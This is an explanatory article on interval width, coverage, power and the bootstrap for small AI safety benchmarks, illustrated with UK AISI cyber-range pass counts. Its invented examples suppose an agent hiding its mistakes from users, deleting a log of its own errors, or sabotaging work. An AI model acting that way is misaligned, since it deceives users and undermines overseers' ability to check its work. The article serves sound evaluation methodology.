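# Statistical power and interval width in small AI safety benchmarks

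## What makes a case decisive, and what do intervals and power measure?

An AI safety benchmark is a set of tasks or scenarios that researchers use to test whether an AI model can do something dangerous or will do something it should not. The result is usually a pass rate, which is the number of cases in which the scored outcome occurred divided by the number of cases counted (the denominator). A "pass" is often an outcome that nobody wants, such as a completed cyberattack.

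A pass rate from a small benchmark is imprecise, and statisticians describe that imprecision mainly with confidence intervals and power. A confidence interval is a range of values for the rate, and it is wide when there are few cases. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Both matter in AI safety because many evaluations rest on ten runs or a dozen tasks, and people then compare the resulting rates between models or against a threshold. Evaluators often calculate neither. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post that reviews research on the problem, they tend to treat language models as deterministic, even though the sampling method, the hardware and the test environment all make results vary between runs.

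### Why the counts are small

Someone has to build each task, and the harder kinds of test need an expert to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built networks of simulated machines with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, is a single task that took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

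Each run also takes time and money. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. A hundred runs at the higher price would cost about $43,000, which a government institute can probably afford. They would take nearly six months back to back, but evaluators can run several at once. Extra runs are therefore expensive but possible, and new tasks seem scarcer.

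Rare behaviour also yields few cases, even when the evaluator can do many runs. Suppose an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) hides a mistake from its user in one run out of 200. A hundred runs have a 61% chance of including no such case. A thousand runs will include about five, and any claim about how or when the agent hides its mistakes will rest on those five.

### Ten attempts at one network

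One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", is a convenient example because the results are public and the numbers are small. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The network has no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. AISI records how many steps each attempt completes and whether it reaches the end.

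In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach the end. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

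AISI first announced the GPT-5.5 count as 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The later count is 3 of 10, and AISI's May post gives no reason for the change. That difference of one run raises the pass rate from 20% to 30%, the smallest change possible with ten cases. The smallest possible change, one divided by the number of cases, is called the step size.

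The Last Ones range is no longer near the limit of what models can do, but the arithmetic for 3 in 10 still holds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes the range's network as small and weakly defended.

### What 3 of 10 leaves open

A task is a distinct problem or scenario, and a run is one attempt at it. The Last Ones counts as one task despite its length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes it as a single long task with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI's "3 of 10" therefore comes from ten runs of one task.

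The observed rate is 30%. The true rate is the share of attempts that the same checkpoint would finish if AISI could keep running it forever under the same conditions, so it can never be observed. If the true rate were exactly 30%, ten runs would produce exactly three finishes only 27% of the time, two or fewer 38% of the time, and four or more 35% of the time. AISI could easily have published 2 of 10 or 4 of 10 for the same model.

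A confidence interval works in the other direction, starting from the result. For 3 finishes in 10, a two-sided 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65% (by the Clopper-Pearson method, one of several). If the true rate were 6.7%, three or more finishes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65.2%, three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. A true rate outside the interval is still possible, but it would mean the ten runs gave a quite unusual result.

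If AISI repeated the whole exercise many times, with ten fresh runs each time, and computed a new interval from each set, coverage would be the share of those intervals that contain the true rate. The procedure is meant to make that share 95%. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 7% and 65%.

With few runs, an interval's actual coverage often differs from its stated level. Ten runs allow only eleven scores, from 0 to 10, and so only eleven intervals. If the true rate is 30%, the intervals for scores of 0 to 6 contain it and those for 7 to 10 do not. Scores of 7 or more come up about 1% of the time at that rate, so the actual coverage is about 99%. Clopper-Pearson intervals are designed so that their coverage never falls below the stated level, which can make them wider than necessary. Other methods give narrower intervals, but their coverage sometimes falls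 below the stated level.

Power belongs to the planning stage, before anyone has results. Say an evaluator wants to raise an alarm when a model's true rate on The Last Ones is above 30%, and will accept a false alarm about one time in twenty. With ten runs the rule has to be "six or more finishes", since a model sitting exactly at 30% would get that far 4.7% of the time. (This is a one-sided test, because only a rate above the bar matters.)

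If the true rate is 60%, twice the bar, the model will finish six or more attempts 63% of the time. This is the test's power against a rate of 60%, and it means that more than one in three evaluations would fail to flag the model. Against a true rate of 40%, the power is only 17%. With twenty runs, the rule becomes "ten or more finishes", the false-alarm rate stays just under 5%, and the power against 60% rises to 87%. These figures treat the 30% bar as fixed. If it is itself an estimate from ten runs of another model, a real difference is even harder to detect.

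A finding of "no significant difference" means very little until the reader knows the test's power. A test that would probably have missed a real difference gives little reason to think there is none.

### How a large count can hide a small one

These calculations take the number of cases as given, but in published evaluations the number that should be used is often much smaller than the headline count. Only decisive cases should be counted. "Decisive case" is a working term, not a standard statistical one, for an independent, conclusively scored case whose outcome could have changed the claim being made.

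The claim determines which cases are decisive. Before April, someone might have claimed that no model could finish The Last Ones, and a single finish was enough to refute that. All ten runs bear on whether Mythos Preview finishes it at least half the time, but they don't settle the question, because 50% lies well inside the interval.

Counting steps instead of runs doesn't help either, because the steps in a run depend on each other. A run that stalls halfway fails the later steps without trying them. In ten runs of 32 steps, the model completed about 220 of 320 steps, but using 320 as the sample size in an interval formula gives a range that is far too narrow.

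Headline counts shrink in three common ways, and invented numbers show them best.

Often the behaviour being tested has no chance to occur in a run, or evaluators can't tell whether it did. Suppose a test of whether an agent deletes a log of its own errors is run 500 times. In 460 runs the agent never comes across the log. In ten of the other 40, the software crashes before the agent has done anything with it. The remaining 30 runs are decisive, because the agent could have deleted the log and the evaluators know whether it did. If it deleted the log in three of them, the headline rate is 3 in 500, or 0.6%, and the rate among decisive runs is 3 in 30, or 10%. The headline rate may be a fair estimate of how often deletion happens in ordinary use, but it is a poor estimate of how often the agent deletes the log when it has the opportunity.

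The Zero Energy results include a mild real example of this. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra finished 11 and had its twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault. That run was neither a pass nor a failure, and AISI's phrase "every completed run" excludes it.

A large number of runs may also come from only a few tasks. For example, a model might be run 40 times on each of five tasks, always passing three and always failing the other two. It would score 120 passes in 200 runs, or 60%. The repeats would add nothing after the first run of each task, and replacing one passed task with one that the model fails would lower the score to 40%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy cannot distinguish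 an agent that fails on a fixed subset of tasks from one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. They propose measuring consistency separately, by running each task several times and checking how closely the outcomes agree.

When a benchmark compares two models, only the tasks on which their results differ help show which model is better. Suppose models A and B both attempt 200 tasks. Both pass 150, both fail 40, and they differ on the remaining ten, where A passes seven and B passes three. A scores 157 and B scores 153, and A's lead comes entirely from those ten tasks, which statisticians call discordant pairs.

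This has happened in AISI's tests. Besides the ranges, AISI has a suite of shorter, narrower hacking tasks, six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Any difference between the two models on these long tasks therefore comes from a single task, and GPT-5.5 also solved that one on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit.

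### These tasks, or tasks like them

The number of decisive cases also depends on how broad the claim is. A score can estimate how the model does on the exact tasks tested, such as how often the same checkpoint would finish The Last Ones if AISI ran it again. It can also estimate how the model would do on similar tasks, such as another small, weakly defended company network that AISI has not built yet.

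The interval from 7% to 65% is a reasonable summary of what the ten runs show about The Last Ones itself, where each run counts as a separate case. The ten runs together count as only one case of how a model handles networks of that kind, because they share one layout and one sequence of obstacles. A model may happen to be good at the twelfth step of this network, or to get stuck there, and that would affect all ten runs.

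AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, shows how much the choice of task can matter. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, against 6 of 10 on The Last Ones. Pooling the newer checkpoint's results gives 9 finishes in 20 runs, or 45%, which accurately describes its performance on those two ranges. But a forecast for a third range would rest on only two cases, which are too few for any interval formula to be of much use.

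AISI leaves the ranges out of its calculation of how long a task models can manage because there are only two of them. It attaches a condition to each estimate for the narrower suite. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided those tasks resemble the ones in the suite. It also warns that a larger sample of long tasks might be harder or easier for the models than the six it has.

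More runs would not close this gap. Between them, the two Astra models finished Zero Energy in all 23 of their completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it. These results leave very little doubt about how those models perform on that network under those conditions, but they cover only one network. Help Net Security lists AISI's own reservations: the network is small, has no real users and sits entirely on the company's premises, which is unusual today, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

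Statistical methods can't resolve some of those reservations. "Tasks like these" can only mean tasks that the evaluators might have drawn in the same way. A hundred more undefended ranges would give a far better estimate for undefended networks, but the rate against a network monitored by a security team would still be unknown.

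## How wide is the interval around a pass rate from ten or twenty cases?

Three finishes in ten attempts on AISI's network range left the true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. An interval that wide is normal for ten cases, and the reason lies in the binomial distribution. This distribution gives the probability of every possible score when the cases are independent and each has the same chance p of a pass. The probability of exactly k passes in n cases is

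C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are the passes. With ten cases there are 120 ways to place three passes. If the true rate is 30%, each of those ways has a probability of 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022, and together they make up the 27% given earlier.

### Where the width comes from

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is p. A pass, which has probability p, lies 1 − p above this average, and a failure, which has probability 1 − p, lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

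The variances of independent cases add up, so the total number of passes in n cases has a variance of np(1 − p). Turning the total into a rate means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of this is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the observed pass rate and the true one. With ten cases and a true rate of 30%, it is 14.5 percentage points. It is largest at a true rate of 50%, at 15.8 points, and falls to 9.5 points at 10%.

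Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n. At a true rate of 30%, it falls from 14.5 points with ten cases to 7.2 with 40 and 3.6 with 160. An evaluator who wants a margin of plus or minus 10 points around 30% needs 81 runs, and a margin of 5 points needs 323. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so at that price 81 runs would cost about $13,600 and 323 runs about $54,300.

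### Four ways to draw the interval

The formula contains p, which is unknown. The common interval methods differ mainly in how they handle this, and the example of 3 passes in 10 shows how much the choice of method matters. All intervals here are two-sided 95% intervals.

The Wald interval, or normal approximation, puts the observed rate r in place of p and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side, since 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within that distance of its centre:

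r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For 3 in 10 this gives 30% plus or minus 28.4 points, or 1.6% to 58.4%. The method works poorly when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. One pass in ten gives an interval from −8.6% to 28.6%, and no passes in ten gives a standard error of zero and so an interval from 0% to 0%. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, finds it surprising that the great majority of introductory and intermediate textbooks still teach the method as the standard one.

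The Wilson interval avoids plugging in the observed rate. It takes every candidate value of p in turn, works out the standard error that this candidate would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. A true rate of 10.8%, for example, implies a standard error of 9.8 points, and 30% is just 1.96 of those away. Solving for the two borderline candidates gives a formula, with z standing for 1.96:

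(r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 passes in 10 cases, the interval is 10.8% to 60.3%. Its centre is 35.6% rather than 30% because the formula pulls the centre towards one half, as if the evaluator had seen about two more passes and two more failures. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which gave the earlier limits of 6.7% and 65.2%, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Whatever the true rate is, the interval has at most a 2.5% chance of falling entirely above it and at most a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below it, so it misses the true rate at most 5% of the time.

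The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution of belief about the true rate before any data. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each pass then multiplies the weight on a candidate rate p by p, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − p. After x passes in n cases, the weights form a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution. For 3 passes in 10 cases, this is Beta(4, 8), whose middle 95% runs from 10.9% to 61.0%. Given the flat prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in that range, a conclusion that a confidence interval doesn't allow. Another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a pass and half a failure where the flat prior adds one of each, and gives 9.3% to 60.6%.

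The Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals are closely related, as Thulin points out in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). Both take their limits from Beta distributions. For 3 passes in 10, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit comes from Beta(3, 8), which has one pass fewer than the flat-prior posterior, and the upper limit comes from Beta(4, 7), which has one failure fewer. The Clopper-Pearson interval is therefore wider at both ends.

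The table gives the width of each interval, in percentage points, when 30% of the cases are passes.

| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 57 | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| 6 of 20 | 40 | 37 | 42 | 38 |
| 15 of 50 | 25 | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| 30 of 100 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| 120 of 400 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With ten cases, the interval's width varies by up to 9 points depending on the method, but with 400 cases the methods give almost the same width. The number of cases matters more than the method throughout. Going from ten cases to twenty narrows the Wilson interval by 12 points, more than any change of method does at ten cases.

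### Why coverage moves in a sawtooth

A method's interval widths don't show how reliable it is. The Wald interval for 3 in 10 is wider than the Wilson interval, yet Wald intervals contain the true rate less often. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) notes the same pattern with 100 cases, where the longest Wald interval is longer than the longest Wilson interval despite lower coverage.

The table gives the exact coverage for ten cases, which is again the total probability of the scores whose intervals contain the true rate.

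| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 90.4% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| 30% | 84.0% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 89.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The flat-prior Beta interval has the same coverage as Wilson at all four rates. Wald's coverage is only 9.6% at a true rate of 1% because ten runs usually contain no passes, and the Wald interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

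Coverage rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the true rate changes, which the table doesn't show. At a true rate of 10%, the Wilson intervals for scores of 0, 1 and 2 out of 10 contain the true rate, but the interval for a score of 3 starts at 10.8% and misses it, so coverage is 93.0%. At a true rate of 11%, the interval for a score of 3 also contains the true rate, and coverage jumps to 98.2%. As the true rate rises further, higher scores whose intervals still miss it become more likely, and coverage falls to 92.9% just below 16.8%. The interval for a score of 4 starts there, and coverage jumps again to 98.4%.

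*Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) describes the same effect when the number of cases changes. At a true rate of 10%, going from ten cases to eleven raises the Wilson interval's coverage from 93.0% to 98.1%, although one more case adds very little information. No method can remove these jumps in coverage entirely, because the observed pass rate moves in steps and so must its interval. The choice of method only determines whether coverage always stays above 95% or sometimes falls below it.

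### A guaranteed level or an average one

Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage whatever the true pass rate. With Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, coverage falls below 95% for some pass rates but is near 95% on average. Statisticians have argued for decades about which approach is better.

Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, argued for judging intervals by their average coverage. They found that coverage tends to be too high for exact intervals such as Clopper-Pearson and too low for Wald intervals, while Wilson's stays close to the stated level even at very small sample sizes. As an easy-to-teach shortcut, they proposed adding two passes and two failures to the data and then using the Wald formula. For 3 passes in 10 cases, this gives 5 in 14 and an interval of 10.6% to 60.8%, almost the same as Wilson's.

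Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval's erratic coverage is far more persistent than people had appreciated, and that the textbook rules for when it is safe can't be trusted. They recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and the Agresti-Coull shortcut for larger ones. A small drawback of the shortcut is that its intervals are on average always the longest among the alternatives to Wald compared in their follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002).

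The main argument for judging an interval by its average coverage is that more conservative intervals require extra runs. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that with 20 cases, Wilson's 95% interval has a mean coverage of 95.3%, averaged over true rates, against 85.1% for Wald. Clopper-Pearson's coverage is higher than the nominal 95%, but its intervals are wider. At an observed rate of 30%, it needs roughly fourteen runs to give an interval as narrow as Wilson's for ten.

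But average coverage across true rates is only informative if the true rate could be anywhere, and dangerous behaviour is often rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1.7% of runs. About 16% of ten-run samples will include at least one incident, and Wilson's interval will then start at 1.8% or higher, which excludes the true rate. Coverage at that rate is therefore only 84%.

*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) adjusts the Clopper-Pearson interval so that its mean coverage is 95% under a chosen prior for the true rate. When the true rate was believed to be near 0 or 1, the adjusted intervals were shorter than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and had better coverage. Wilson seemed preferable for rates closer to one half. The adjusted intervals' coverage may be bad if the true rate is far from the values the prior favored.

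Two-sided coverage also adds together the misses on each side, so an interval can miss too often on one side and too rarely on the other and still look fine in total. According to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021), Wilson's coverage looks better in the usual two-sided plots than in one-sided ones. This matters because many safety claims are one-sided. Someone who wants to know whether a model sabotages its work in fewer than 5% of runs cares about the upper limit and hardly at all about the lower one.

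The argument for average coverage doesn't seem to have persuaded practitioners. Thulin noted that exact intervals remained abundant in applied research despite the criticism, and *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that people often regard Clopper-Pearson as the "gold standard". Its guaranteed coverage is probably worth the extra width when an evaluator makes a single claim that a rare danger stays below some level, since there are no other claims to average it with. Wilson is the more sensible choice for describing middling scores across many models.

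### When nothing happens in any run

A safety test often ends with no incidents at all, and here the exact method is simple enough to do by hand. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no incidents in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 incidents in 10 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the incident rate is 25.9%. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would have a 5.6% chance of producing no incidents in a ten-run test.

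The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The equation n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) then becomes roughly −np = −3.

| Runs without an incident | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
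| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |

The rule always gives a bound slightly higher than the exact one. It can also be used to work out how many clean runs a claim needs. An evaluator needs 299 clean runs to put the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. For the agent in the earlier example that hides its mistakes in one run out of 200, a test would have needed at least 598 clean runs to show that its rate was below 0.5%.

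The same calculation works for a perfect score, with passes and failures swapped. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs on that range, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true completion rate is 78%.

These figures are one-sided. A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows at most a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above its upper limit, so for 0 in 10 it runs from 0% to 30.8%. That upper limit is about 5 points higher than the one-sided figure, so anyone comparing two reports needs to know which kind each one gives.

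The approximate methods are weakest here. Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound for 0 in 10 is 21.3%. But a model with a true rate of 22% would produce ten clean runs 8.3% of the time, so the bound would fall below the true rate more often than the nominal 5%.

The flat-prior Beta interval can exclude plausible rates near zero. For a result of 0 in 10, its middle 95% is 0.2% to 28.5%, because it cuts 2.5% of the distribution off each end. This excludes a true rate of one in a thousand, which is compatible with ten clean runs. Taking the 95% of the distribution with the highest density fixes this and gives an interval of 0% to 23.8%. In *Construction of Confidence Intervals*, which compares the methods at 100 cases, highest-density intervals also had better coverage than Wilson intervals for rates near 0% and 100%, and were shorter there.

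### Miller's standard errors and the case against them

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), at Anthropic, urged people who evaluate language models to treat a benchmark as an experiment and report a standard error with every score. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on that population. For example, a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points.

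Miller gets the standard errors from the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results is nearly normally distributed, however the individual results are distributed, as long as their variance is finite. The 95% interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For pass/fail tasks, this is the Wald interval.

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept that evaluations need error bars but object to computing them this way on small benchmarks. They point out that benchmarks are shrinking as tasks become harder and labels more expensive. The AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, has 75 tasks. FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. A large benchmark that reports its sub-tasks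 separately has the same difficulty in each one.

To test the methods, they simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. For each evaluation, they computed intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and they counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. These coverage figures barely changed across five runs of the whole experiment with different random seeds.

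The central-limit intervals contained the true rate less often than stated at every size. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues call the overall pattern "fairly catastrophic", which fits the smaller sizes better than this fairly mild shortfall. With ten questions and the same even spread of true rates, average coverage works out at 77%, so an evaluator who expects to be wrong one time in twenty would be wrong nearly one time in four. Bootstrap intervals also had low coverage, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which came close to the stated level throughout.

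The good result for the Bayesian intervals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same flat distribution that the intervals used as their prior. A 95% credible interval always has an average coverage of exactly 95% over its own prior, so the intervals were almost certain to do well. A second simulation tested a wrong prior by drawing true rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, which errs on the side of caution, and the problem faded as the number of questions grew. Other simulations fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. None of these checks was aimed at behaviour as rare as 1%, where the choice of method matters a great deal. The Wilson interval's good result doesn't depend on a prior in this way, and it agrees with Agresti and Coull's much earlier findings.

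Bowyer and colleagues' real example is a 20-question tool-use benchmark from the software company LangChain. An agent has to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, each of which types one letter. In their earlier preprint, the central-limit interval ran past the end of the scale for GPT-4, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, all old models now, and collapsed to a single point for some other models. With 20 questions, any score from 1 to 3 or from 17 to 19 produces a limit below 0% or above 100%, and a score of 0 or 20 produces an interval with no width. A model with 19 correct answers would get an interval from 85% to 105%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

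The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller states that the method needs "a large number of questions" and advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues write that they "do not disagree" with using the central limit theorem when its assumptions hold, and they consider it appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough, so there is no reason to risk relying on the theorem when the better methods take a few lines of code and almost no computing time. Later work that draws on both papers includes *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which is about using earlier results to plan the precision of an evaluation.

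The disagreement is about benchmarks of a few hundred questions or fewer. Miller does apply the method to one of these in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where one example uses HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. At that size, the Wald and Wilson intervals differ little for a score in the middle of the range. If a model gets 137 questions right, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%.

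The choice of interval method makes a large difference when the outcome is rare, even with more than twenty cases. Suppose a test finds one incident in 200 runs. The Wald interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, while the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both reach up to 2.8%. An evaluator using Wald would conclude that the true rate is below 2%, which the data don't support. The normal approximation behind the Wald interval fails because only one incident occurred, even though there were 200 runs. Bowyer and colleagues refuse to name a sample size above which the approximation is always safe, and this example is a good reason to do the same.

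## What does the bootstrap do with a handful of passes and failures?

The Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals come from formulas for pass rates. The bootstrap is a simulation method that produces an interval for almost any score, and evaluators often use it for pass rates. It estimates how much a score would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the existing results. Its simplest form is the percentile bootstrap. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, describes the percentile bootstrap and the Wald interval as the methods that researchers use most, but they were the least accurate in Anglin's simulations.

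### Resampling ten runs

For the 3 finishes in 10 on AISI's network range, a two-sided 95% percentile bootstrap works like this:

1. Draw one of the ten results at random, note it and put it back. Do this ten times to get a "resample" of ten results. Some of the original runs will usually appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute the pass rate in the resample.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 1,000.
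4. Sort the 1,000 rates and take the 25th and the 975th as the ends of the interval.

Each draw has a 30% chance of being a finish, regardless of the other draws. The number of finishes in a resample therefore follows the binomial distribution for ten cases and a rate of 30%. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2019), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, point out that for pass/fail data, resampling is the same as generating new data from a binomial distribution at the observed rate. The simulation is therefore unnecessary, because the probabilities are easy to calculate:

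| Finishes in the resample | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 95.3% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% | 100% |

The interval runs from the first count at which the running total reaches 2.5% to the first count at which it reaches 97.5%. Those counts are zero and six, so the interval is 0% to 60%.

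A resample of ten results has only eleven possible pass rates, so the ends of the interval fall on multiples of 10%. Running more resamples reduces the noise that the simulation adds, but it doesn't change this. With 1,000 resamples, the lower end comes out at 10% instead of 0% about one time in four, because the 2.8% chance of a resample with no passes is so close to the 2.5% cutoff. With 10,000 resamples, this happens about 2% of the time.

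The lower end of 0% is also impossible, because a model with no chance of finishing the range could not have finished it three times. The Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 6.7% and the Wilson interval at 10.8%. Both methods exclude zero once there is a single pass.

The bootstrap also makes this mistake with larger samples. If k of n cases pass and n is large, the chance that a resample contains no passes is about e⁻ᵏ, which is 37% for one pass, 14% for two, 5% for three and 1.8% for four. The lower end of a 95% interval is zero whenever this chance is at least 2.5%. So with nine or more cases, one, two or three passes always give an interval that starts at 0%.

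### When every run has the same result

If a model fails all ten runs, every bootstrap resample consists of ten failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Likewise, ten passes in ten runs give an interval from 100% to 100%. Changing the number of resamples or the confidence level makes no difference. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, so its bootstrap interval would also run from 100% to 100%, although the one-sided 95% exact lower bound is 78%.

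This collapse has a large effect on coverage when the outcome is rare. The bootstrap intervals for the lower scores out of ten are:

| Passes in 10 | Percentile bootstrap interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0% to 30% |
| 2 | 0% to 50% |
| 3 | 0% to 60% |
| 4 | 10% to 70% |
| 5 | 20% to 80% |

If the true rate is 5%, only the intervals for scores of 1, 2 and 3 contain it. Those scores have probabilities of 31.5%, 7.5% and 1.0%, so the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 40%. Nearly all of the misses come from the 59.9% of samples that score 0.

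The bootstrap interval's coverage can't be higher than the probability of seeing at least one event, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 5%, this ceiling reaches 95% only with at least 59 cases. At a true rate of 1%, it takes 299, which is also how many runs without an event it takes for an exact one-sided 95% bound to fall below 1%.

Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the bootstrap's exact coverage and use it to confirm Wang's earlier result that the bootstrap's lowest coverage is zero at any sample size and confidence level. However many cases there are, the true rate can be so low that the sample will almost certainly contain no events. With 1,000 cases and a true rate of one in 10,000, coverage is below 10%.

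The bootstrap does better at middling rates. The next table gives exact coverage for ten cases and two-sided 95% intervals.

| True rate | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.0% | 91.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 79.3% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 25% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 35% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| 45% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 97.2% |

When the true rate is 45%, the bootstrap interval is as good as the Wilson interval, but when the true rate is 5%, the bootstrap interval misses it more often than it contains it. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for each interval, so a lack of resamples doesn't explain the low bootstrap coverage they found.

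### Zero completions in MedSPOT

Intervals from 0% to 0% do appear in published results. *MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on medical imaging software. The model is given a screenshot and an instruction, such as to open a file, and has to choose where to click. A task usually has two or three steps, and the model completes it only if every click lands on the right element. The benchmark has 216 tasks, and the intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of them.

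Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, completed no tasks, and their published 95% intervals run from 0.00 to 0.00. The bootstrap would have given the same interval if the benchmark had contained only two tasks, because it treats the observed rate as the true rate. The intervals therefore can't confirm, as Shakeel and colleagues say they do, that such models fail to complete any multi-step task "regardless of sampling variation".

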